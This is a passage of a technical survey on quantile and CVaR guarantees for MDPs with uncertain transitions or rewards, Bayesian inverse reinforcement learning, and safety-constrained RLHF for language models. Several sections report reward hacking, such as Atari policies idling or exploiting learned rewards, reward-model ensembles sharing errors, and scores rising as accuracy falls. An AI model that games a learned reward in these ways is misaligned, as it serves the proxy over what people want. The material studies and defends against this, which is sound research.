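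With 100 posterior draws, the 80% credible region has an L1 radius of 0.277. In its worst model, the bad state has probability 0.18 and the return is 0.025. Lobo and colleagues give the true 20% quantile of the return as 0.17, which is slightly too high. The return is 0.25 − 1.25p₃, where p₃ is the probability of the bad state. Under the posterior, p₃ is Beta(1, 20), so its 80% quantile is 1 − 0.2^(1/20), or about 0.077, and the 20% quantile of the return is about 0.153. The policy's return is at least 0.17 with a probability of only 73%, rather than 80%.

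The credible region still gives up most of the achievable guarantee. The posterior is most uncertain about how the probability divides between the first two states, so the region has to be wide to cover this. The division does not matter, because both states yield 0.25, but an L1 ball that allows large errors there allows equally large errors in p₃. The posterior probability that p₃ reaches 0.18 is only 1.9%, so a guarantee requested at 80% confidence holds at about 98%.

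Behzadian, Russel, Petrik and Ho turned this observation into a theorem in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2021). They define the span of a set as the largest difference between two of its members in the average value of the next state, including any reward for the transition. The guaranteed return is then below the best possible quantile by at most the largest span of any state-action pair's set, divided by 1 − γ, whatever the sets' volumes.

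They therefore reshape the sets. Their algorithm first solves the MDP for the posterior mean to get approximate values. It then weights the distance so that errors count more for next states whose values are far from the middle. Last, it recomputes the radius so that each region again has the required probability. In the example with three final states, they report that the guarantee rises from −0.06 with equal weights to 0.16. A valid 80% guarantee cannot exceed 0.153, so the second figure must include sampling or rounding error.

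The table shows results for five test problems at δ = 0.05 with L1 sets. The loss is the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the mean model, as a share of that best return. A loss of zero may be impossible.

| Loss | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
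| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Reshaping helps much more with Bayesian sets than with frequentist ones. In the 200-state cart-pole problem, it raises the Bayesian guarantee from 23% to 88% of the mean-model return but hardly changes the frequentist one. For inventory management, no version with L1 sets guarantees more than about a tenth of the mean-model return. Every version keeps the δ/(SA) split, which Behzadian and colleagues consider impractical when there are many states and actions.

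### One value function is enough

Petrik and Russel had already questioned whether the set needs to contain the true model. When it does, the robust update does not exceed the true update for any value function v, and the planner gets a valid bound for every policy. But the planner will use only one policy, with one robust value function v̂, so the inequality only needs to hold for v̂ in each state.

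If the true update of v̂ is at least v̂ in every state, applying the true update again cannot lower the result, because Bellman updates preserve order. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true values, so those values are at least v̂.

This relaxation suits the Bayesian setting, where the data are fixed and v̂ does not depend on which model is true. In the frequentist setting, v̂ and the error in the estimated probabilities both vary with the random data, so a frequentist guarantee usually requires a bound that holds for many value functions at once.

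For a single value function v, the planner can compute the δ/(SA)-quantile of Σ p(s′) v(s′) from posterior draws. A set of transition distributions is safe for v if it contains at least one p for which this sum is no higher than that quantile. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with one value function and builds the smallest L1 ball that is safe for it. It then solves the robust MDP and checks whether the ball is also safe for the resulting value function. If not, it adds that function to its list and builds a larger ball that is safe for every function on the list. If the algorithm does not stop by itself, the planner can use ordinary credible regions wherever the check still fails.

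The first experiment compared the methods on a single update with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated data sets of each size. A 95% guarantee should fail in about 5% of cases. RSVF failed at about that rate, while the Hoeffding and credible regions never failed. In two complete MDPs, RSVF again gave higher guarantees than credible regions, but none of the robust methods failed, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

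### Taking the quantile inside the update

If only the quantile of the next value matters, the planner does not need to build a set. Lobo, Cousins, Zick and Petrik put the quantile directly into the Bellman update in 2023:

v(s) ← max over a of VaR_δ′ [ Σ_(s′) p(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

Here p is random under the posterior, and δ′ is the risk level for a single state and can differ from δ. The reward may depend on the next state.

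Repeating the update leads to the same values from any starting point. If v rises by a constant c in every state, the result rises by γc, because the probabilities add up to 1 and adding a constant to a random quantity adds the same constant to its VaR. Raising v in any state never lowers the result. It follows that if two value functions differ by at most c, they differ by at most γc after the update. Since γ < 1, repeated updates shrink the difference to zero, so there is exactly one fixed point v̂.

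With δ′ = δ/S, v̂ is a lower bound on the policy's true values with probability at least 1 − δ. A deterministic policy uses one action in each state, so the bound depends on only S true one-step values. Each is below its quantile with probability at most δ/S, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them is. The bound then follows from the argument about repeated updates. Credible regions have to divide δ by S · A because they cover every action.

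The method needs only posterior draws:

1. Draw M models and set v to zero.
2. For each state and action, compute the one-step value in every model and take the δ′-quantile of the M results.
3. Set v(s) to the quantile of the best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v hardly changes.

One pass over all states takes about S²AM multiplications. For 50 states, 5 actions and 1,000 models, this is 12.5 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's mixed-integer program timed out on much smaller problems. If the posterior is normal, the planner can replace step 2 with a formula, the mean minus Φ⁻¹(1 − δ′) standard deviations. Otherwise, small tails cause the same difficulty as before. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.001, so the quantile of 1,000 values depends on the lowest one or two.

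### Two states with a 4% risk each

The fixed point of a quantile Bellman update is usually not the quantile of the return. Suppose a policy visits two states in turn, without discounting. Each state's reward is 0 with 4% posterior probability and 1 otherwise, independently of the other. Each reward has a 5% quantile of 1, so the update gives a value of 2. The total reward is 2 with probability 0.9216 and at least 1 with probability 0.9984, so its 5% quantile is 1.

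| Risk level in each state | Quantile per state | Sum | True 5% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With δ′ = 5%, the planner ignores the 4% risk in both states and gives a guarantee of 2, which the policy fails to reach in 7.8% of models. With δ′ = δ/S = 2.5%, the planner assumes both states fail, though the probability that both fail is only 0.16%. No single risk level applied to both states gives the right answer, because levels below 4% give 0 and levels of 4% or more give 2.

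An unequal split works in this case. Allowing a 4% risk in one state and 1% in the other gives a sum of 1, and the risks still total 5%. In general, though, the best split depends on the policy and the whole posterior.

With more states, the main loss comes from adding up bad cases that are unlikely to coincide. Suppose a policy visits 100 states once each, again without discounting, and the expected payoffs have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so its 5% quantile is 16.45 below the mean. With δ′ = 0.0005, each state's quantile is 3.29 below its mean, and the margins add up to 329, which is 20 times the margin needed for the total. Dividing δ by 100 accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 10 would be present even at δ′ = 0.05, because adding separate quantiles ignores the cancellation between good and bad errors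 in different states.

Lobo and colleagues bound how much their method can lose. The best possible quantile exceeds the method's guaranteed return by at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · max over s, a of { VaR_(1−(1−δ)/S) − VaR_(δ/S) }

where both quantiles are of the one-step value at v̂. For 50 states and δ = 0.05, the expression in braces is the distance between the 98.1% and 0.1% quantiles. If the posterior is normal and γ = 0.95, the bound comes to about 103 standard deviations of a one-step value. It tends to zero as data accumulate, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of observations, but it is too loose to reassure a planner with little data.

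### How much smaller the implied sets are

The quantile update is equivalent to a robust MDP update whose uncertainty set depends on the value function v. For a given v, the set contains every p under which the average value is at least the quantile, whereas a credible region stays the same for all value functions.

Lobo and colleagues compare set sizes in the limit of plentiful data, where the posterior is approximately normal. A set that protects every value function separately is then an ellipsoid with a radius of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ′) standard deviations. An ellipsoid that contains the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ′ needs a radius of √χ² standard deviations, where χ² is the (1 − δ′)-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Any other credible region must extend at least this much further than the smaller ellipsoid in some direction.

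At δ′ = 0.05, the ratio of the two radii is 1.9 for 5 states, 5.0 for 50 and 14 for 500, so it grows roughly with √S. The ball of radius 2.448 in the Bernstein approximation can be small for the same reason. The comparison covers a single state-action pair, so it leaves out the loss from adding margins across states, which affects both methods.

### Tests on four problems

Lobo and colleagues tested the quantile update on a five-state swimming problem, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest-control problem with 50 states and 5 actions, in two versions with different numbers of posterior draws. They trained each method on random subsets of the sampled models and evaluated its policies on separate models from the same posterior. The table gives the 5% quantile of the return on these test models, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher values are better.

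| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population-Small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile update | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| Quantile update, normal formula | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible region, optimised L1 | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
| Credible region, equal-weight L1 | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.7 ± 0.0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
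| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |

The quantile update has a clear advantage over credible regions only in the two pest-control problems. In RiverSwim, the differences among these methods are well within the margin of error. In the inventory problem, the soft-robust method, whose objective includes the mean return, has the highest 5% quantile, although it is not designed to maximise that quantile. It also does better than the quantile update in RiverSwim and Population at δ = 0.30. Lobo and colleagues suspect that its emphasis on the mean helps when the planner needs less protection.

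The table compares the policies themselves, not the returns that each method guarantees in advance. A planner does not have to rely on those guarantees, because fresh posterior draws can certify any finished policy. The planner can therefore run the quantile update at several values of δ′ between δ/S and δ, add a soft-robust policy to the candidates, choose the one with the best quantile on one set of sampled models, and certify it on another set. All these models come from the same posterior, so neither this procedure nor the experiment can detect a bad prior.

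## Unknown rewards and unknown safety costs, 2018–2026

A planner may know exactly how a system responds to every action but not what people want the system to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from people's behaviour. Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so the planner again has a posterior, this time over reward functions, and can look for a policy that does well with high posterior probability. If the transitions are known, this is easier than planning with uncertain transitions, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards.

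### From choices to a posterior over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a model of how a demonstrator chooses. Let Q_R(s, a) be the best return available after action a in state s if R is the true reward function. The model gives this choice the probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(c Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q_R(s, b))

where c expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at c = 1 and almost always at c = 10. Multiplying the probabilities of all observed choices gives the likelihood of R, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior. The planner samples reward functions from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, solving an MDP for each candidate. People can also compare whole trajectories. The likelihood then uses the total reward of each trajectory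 in place of Q_R, and the planner has no MDP to solve.

### Bounding the shortfall

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, bound how much a policy loses by not knowing the demonstrator's rewards. For each sampled reward function, they compute the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy under evaluation. This shortfall is a loss, so they want an upper bound on its (1 − δ)-quantile. They sort the N sampled shortfalls from smallest to largest and report the one with rank

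k = ⌈N(1 − δ) + Φ⁻¹(1 − β) √(Nδ(1 − δ)) − ½⌉

With N = 1,000 and δ = β = 0.05, k is 961, so the bound is the 40th largest shortfall. This is a normal approximation to the scenario method for a fixed policy with some scenarios discarded. It assumes independent draws, but Markov chain draws are correlated, so the true sampling confidence is usually below 95%.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, but it multiplies every shortfall by the same number. Brown and Niekum therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features and fix the sum of the absolute weights at 1.

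They tested the method on 200 random grids of 81 cells, with eight terrain types of unknown value. At δ = 0.05, the average bound is 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and the true shortfall is within the bound in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gives 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine. Both figures are useless because no shortfall in these grids can exceed 10. The older bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

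The older bound does not rely on a prior, however, and the test suited the Bayesian one because the demonstrations were optimal, as the high value of c assumed. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate for c up to 10, but at c = 50 they often fell below the true shortfall.

In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum compared three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The VaR bound was 0.85 for a safe driver who prefers the right lane, 1.09 for one who ignores other cars, and 2.44 for one who tries to hit them. Under a worst-case bound, the safe driver ranked last, because the demonstrator had used the lanes differently and the bound allowed for reward functions that depend mostly on lanes. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used VaR bounds to judge when a robot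 has seen enough demonstrations.

### Low quantiles and reward hacking

A policy can score highly on a learned reward by exploiting the reward's errors, which is called reward hacking. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tested whether a low quantile exposes such policies in Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play. A neural network first learns to describe each screen by 64 features. Only the weights of these features remain uncertain, so a laptop can draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes, whereas the standard method would take more than ten hours for a single draw.

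The table compares policies partly trained on the true game score, policies that do nothing useful, and, for Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

| Policy | Posterior mean | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, takes no action | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
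| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the highest mean but a low 5% quantile. In Breakout, the best policy has the lowest 5% quantile. Choosing by the 5% quantile would have selected the best partly trained policy in both games, avoiding the idle policies but giving up a Breakout score almost ten times higher.

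Both results arose because the policies behaved unlike the demonstrations. A policy's return is the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by a weight, so uncertainty about the weights matters most for policies with large totals. The idle Beam Rider policy lasted 99,994 steps, 34 times as long as the best partly trained one. The strong Breakout policy also played for much longer than the others and reached bricks that no demonstration had reached. A low quantile indicates that the data leave a policy's return uncertain, which can be true of an excellent policy as well as a bad one.

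More data can settle which it is. Brown and colleagues added one recording of the strong Breakout policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The strong policy's 5% quantile rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

### A linear program for CVaR over rewards

Bounding a given policy is easier than finding the best one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace VaR with CVaR because maximising VaR is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. Their method, BROIL, uses N sampled reward vectors r₁, …, r_N with probabilities f₁, …, f_N. A policy with occupancy measure d has return rᵢᵀd under sample i. Substituting these returns into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

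CVaR_δ = max over t of { t − (1/δ) Σ fᵢ (t − rᵢᵀd)₊ }

A new variable zᵢ for each sample can replace the positive part, which is not linear. The planner maximises t − (1/δ) Σ fᵢzᵢ over d, t and z, subject to zᵢ ≥ t − rᵢᵀd and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i. As in Delage and Mannor's program, d must also satisfy the balance equations and have no negative entries.

Increasing zᵢ more than necessary lowers the objective, so at the optimum zᵢ equals the positive part. The objective and constraints are now linear. The balance equations contain only the known transition probabilities, so one occupancy measure works for all the sampled rewards, which is not possible when the transitions are uncertain.

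The linear program has S · A + N + 1 variables, none of them binary. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Their method can also maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, the soft-robust objective that Lobo and colleagues studied for uncertain transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown transitions by replacing the linear program with gradient steps.

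In a machine-replacement problem with four states, delaying replacement has a low average cost but may be very expensive, especially for old machines. With 2,000 sampled cost functions, the policy with the best mean never replaces parts, while the policy with the best CVaR at δ = 0.01 always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. At this risk level, CVaR depends on only 20 of the samples.

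A second experiment shows that a cautious policy depends on what the planner measures. The demonstrator crosses white cells and avoids red ones on the way to an exit, but the demonstration doesn't cover one corner, where the shortest route crosses red cells. Maximising the CVaR of the return leads to a shortcut through one red cell, since the white cells probably carry a penalty too. If the planner maximises the CVaR of the policy's advantage over the demonstrator, the policy avoids red cells completely. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so the worst samples for this comparison are those in which red cells carry a large penalty.

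In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which choices are best, so the planner cannot infer that constant from demonstrations. The constant can still determine which samples count as the worst 5% when the planner measures absolute returns, but it cancels out when the planner compares returns with the demonstrator's.

### Separate limits on safety costs

A planner who wants to keep safety apart from performance can give it its own budget. Let h be an uncertain vector of safety costs, one for each state-action pair, and b the budget. With known transitions, the problem is

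maximise rᵀd subject to P(hᵀd ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

*A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process* (2023) studies problems of this form with random rewards and one or more constraints. If h has a normal posterior and δ ≤ 1/2, the chance constraint is a cone constraint, like the objective in Delage and Mannor's program. If h is represented by a list of sampled costs, using a CVaR constraint instead keeps the problem linear and guarantees that the chance constraint holds on those samples.

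The same words can also describe a constraint on individual runs. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the total discounted cost of a run must stay within budget with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that under every plausible model, a policy costs 0 in 90% of runs and 10 in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets a budget of 2 on expected cost with posterior probability 1. But it has a 10% aleatoric risk of exceeding that budget in any run, so it violates a constraint that 95% of runs stay within budget.

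### A safety test for language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off between helpfulness and harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a second model that scores harm as a cost. Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, using a penalty whose weight changes during training (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025).

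Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one with a method called HC-RLHF, which divides the prompts into two sets. On the first set, they train the model under a pessimistic constraint:

mean cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

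Here τ is the threshold, and K grows as δ or the amount of data shrinks. K is set several times larger than for a single statistical test because training repeatedly uses the same data to search for a model that looks safe.

The algorithm uses the second set for a safety test. It computes an upper confidence bound on the finished model's mean cost with Student's t-test and releases the model only if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". If the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples, the probability of releasing a model whose mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ.

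Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with the smallest model at δ = 0.1, and none produced an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 safe results in a row would be about 4%. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials do not show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run per threshold, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while the comparison method met only the first three.

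GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. The difference in harmlessness could plausibly be due to chance.

### What the 90% refers to

HC-RLHF gives a frequentist guarantee, which limits how often the whole procedure would release an unsafe model if someone repeated it with new data. It does not give the probability that a particular released model is safe. Suppose the limit is 10%, 90% of candidates are unsafe, and the test passes 10% of unsafe candidates and 90% of safe ones. The procedure then releases an unsafe model in 9% of runs, which is within the limit, and a safe one in another 9%, so half of the released models are unsafe.

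A posterior guarantee would give that probability, which is more directly useful for a release decision, but it would depend on a prior. HC-RLHF's guarantee needs no prior but assumes that future users send the same kinds of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that prompts may change, for instance when users rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

Both the constraint and the test assume that the learned cost model is correct, so the guarantee does not cover errors in that model. Even the zero point of the cost scale is uncertain. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms and train only on comparisons, which depend on the difference between two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, so the comparisons cannot establish that an average cost below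 0 means the responses are harmless.

### Quantiles over responses and examples

HC-RLHF limits the average cost, so a model can meet the limit and still give a few very harmful responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Their method, RAD, adds up the improvements across all quantiles and requires a minimum total. It can give the high-cost quantiles more weight, but quantiles that get worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model's responses cost 4 or 10 with equal probability, and the new model's cost 0 or 12. The new model improves by 4 in the better half of cases, which gives a total of 2 with equal weights. It therefore meets a requirement of 2 even though its worst responses cost more than the reference model's. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure alone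 does not certify an improvement at every quantile.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. At most 5% of a set of safe example responses may become less likely by more than a tolerance of 0.1, measured in log-probability. To make this constraint differentiable, they replace the indicator of a violation with the generating function that leads to CVaR. They fix its scale in advance, though, and with their settings the condition becomes

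average of max(degradation, 0) ≤ 0.005

This is much stricter than the original constraint. If every example degraded by 0.09, none would exceed the tolerance, but the average degradation would be 18 times the limit.

The experiments mix harmful examples into the training data in a one-to-one ratio. Before this training, a safety-trained version of the Qwen-3.5-4B model gave harmful responses to 35% of test prompts. After training on grade-school mathematics, it did so for 64% of prompts without protection and 36% with the constraint. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 17% to 63% without protection, but only to 27% with the constraint. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, the constraint kept harmful responses at 34% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The 5% limit applies to deterioration relative to the starting model, which already gave many harmful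 responses, so it does not mean that 95% of responses are safe.

### Uncertain reward models

The quantiles in these two language-model methods cover responses or examples, with the cost model or the reference responses held fixed. Other researchers treat the reward model itself as uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's uncertain reward r with the pessimistic value

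−κ ln E[exp(−r/κ)]

where κ > 0 controls the degree of pessimism. A very large κ gives the mean, and κ close to zero gives the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution, the formula is the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ. It is the expression inside EVaR without the term for δ, so it becomes a lower bound on the δ-quantile if the planner also subtracts κ ln(1/δ).

Other work estimates quantiles or intervals directly. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Dorka (2024) that optimises the lower quantiles of a learned reward distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles and uses the width of the resulting interval to measure uncertainty during training. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of computing upper and lower confidence bounds for each response.

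Quantiles for single responses, like quantiles for single states, do not determine the quantile of the policy's average reward. Independent errors largely cancel in the average, but an error shared by all responses does not, and the separate quantiles do not show which case applies.

The reward distribution may also reflect disagreement among people, which more data would not remove. Small samples are another problem, since many methods represent uncertainty with an ensemble of only three to ten separately trained reward models. Even if five such models were independent draws from a correct posterior, the lowest of their scores would exceed the true 5% quantile 77% of the time.

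### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

These quantiles cover only the reward functions the planner has considered. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a delicate floor, and its reward model has no feature for floor damage. The shortcut scores higher under every sampled reward function, so it also has the higher mean, 5% quantile and worst case. Choosing a smaller δ does not change this, because the posterior gives no weight to reward functions that penalise floor damage.

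A wrong model of human behaviour causes the same problem. If one option is worth 1 more to a person than another and the true c is 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time. A planner who assumes c = 10 infers from these choices that the difference is only 0.1. With more data the posterior narrows around 0.1, and every quantile converges to this wrong value. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. They analyse how far it can depart from each model before the inferred rewards become wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the error in the inferred rewards by their distance from the true rewards.

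Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members make similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models jointly scored another model's answers to mathematics problems. After long training, the answers' scores kept rising while their accuracy fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble's members share a bias, enlarging the ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

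A planner can limit the damage from a missing part of the reward by staying close to the demonstrator. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward function. If the absolute differences between two policies' occupancy measures sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and the missing part of the reward never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, then it can change the difference between their returns by at most 0.5. This protection is only as good as the demonstrator, and it weakens as the policy departs from the demonstrator's behavior to improve on it.

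The planner can also reserve part of its allowed risk for the chance that the true reward lies outside the set. If that chance is 3% and the overall risk limit is 5%, the risk within the set can be at most about 2.1%. If the chance is above 5%, a quantile over the set cannot by itself support a 95% guarantee. The planner would first need evidence from outside the model, such as people's judgments of what the finished policy does.
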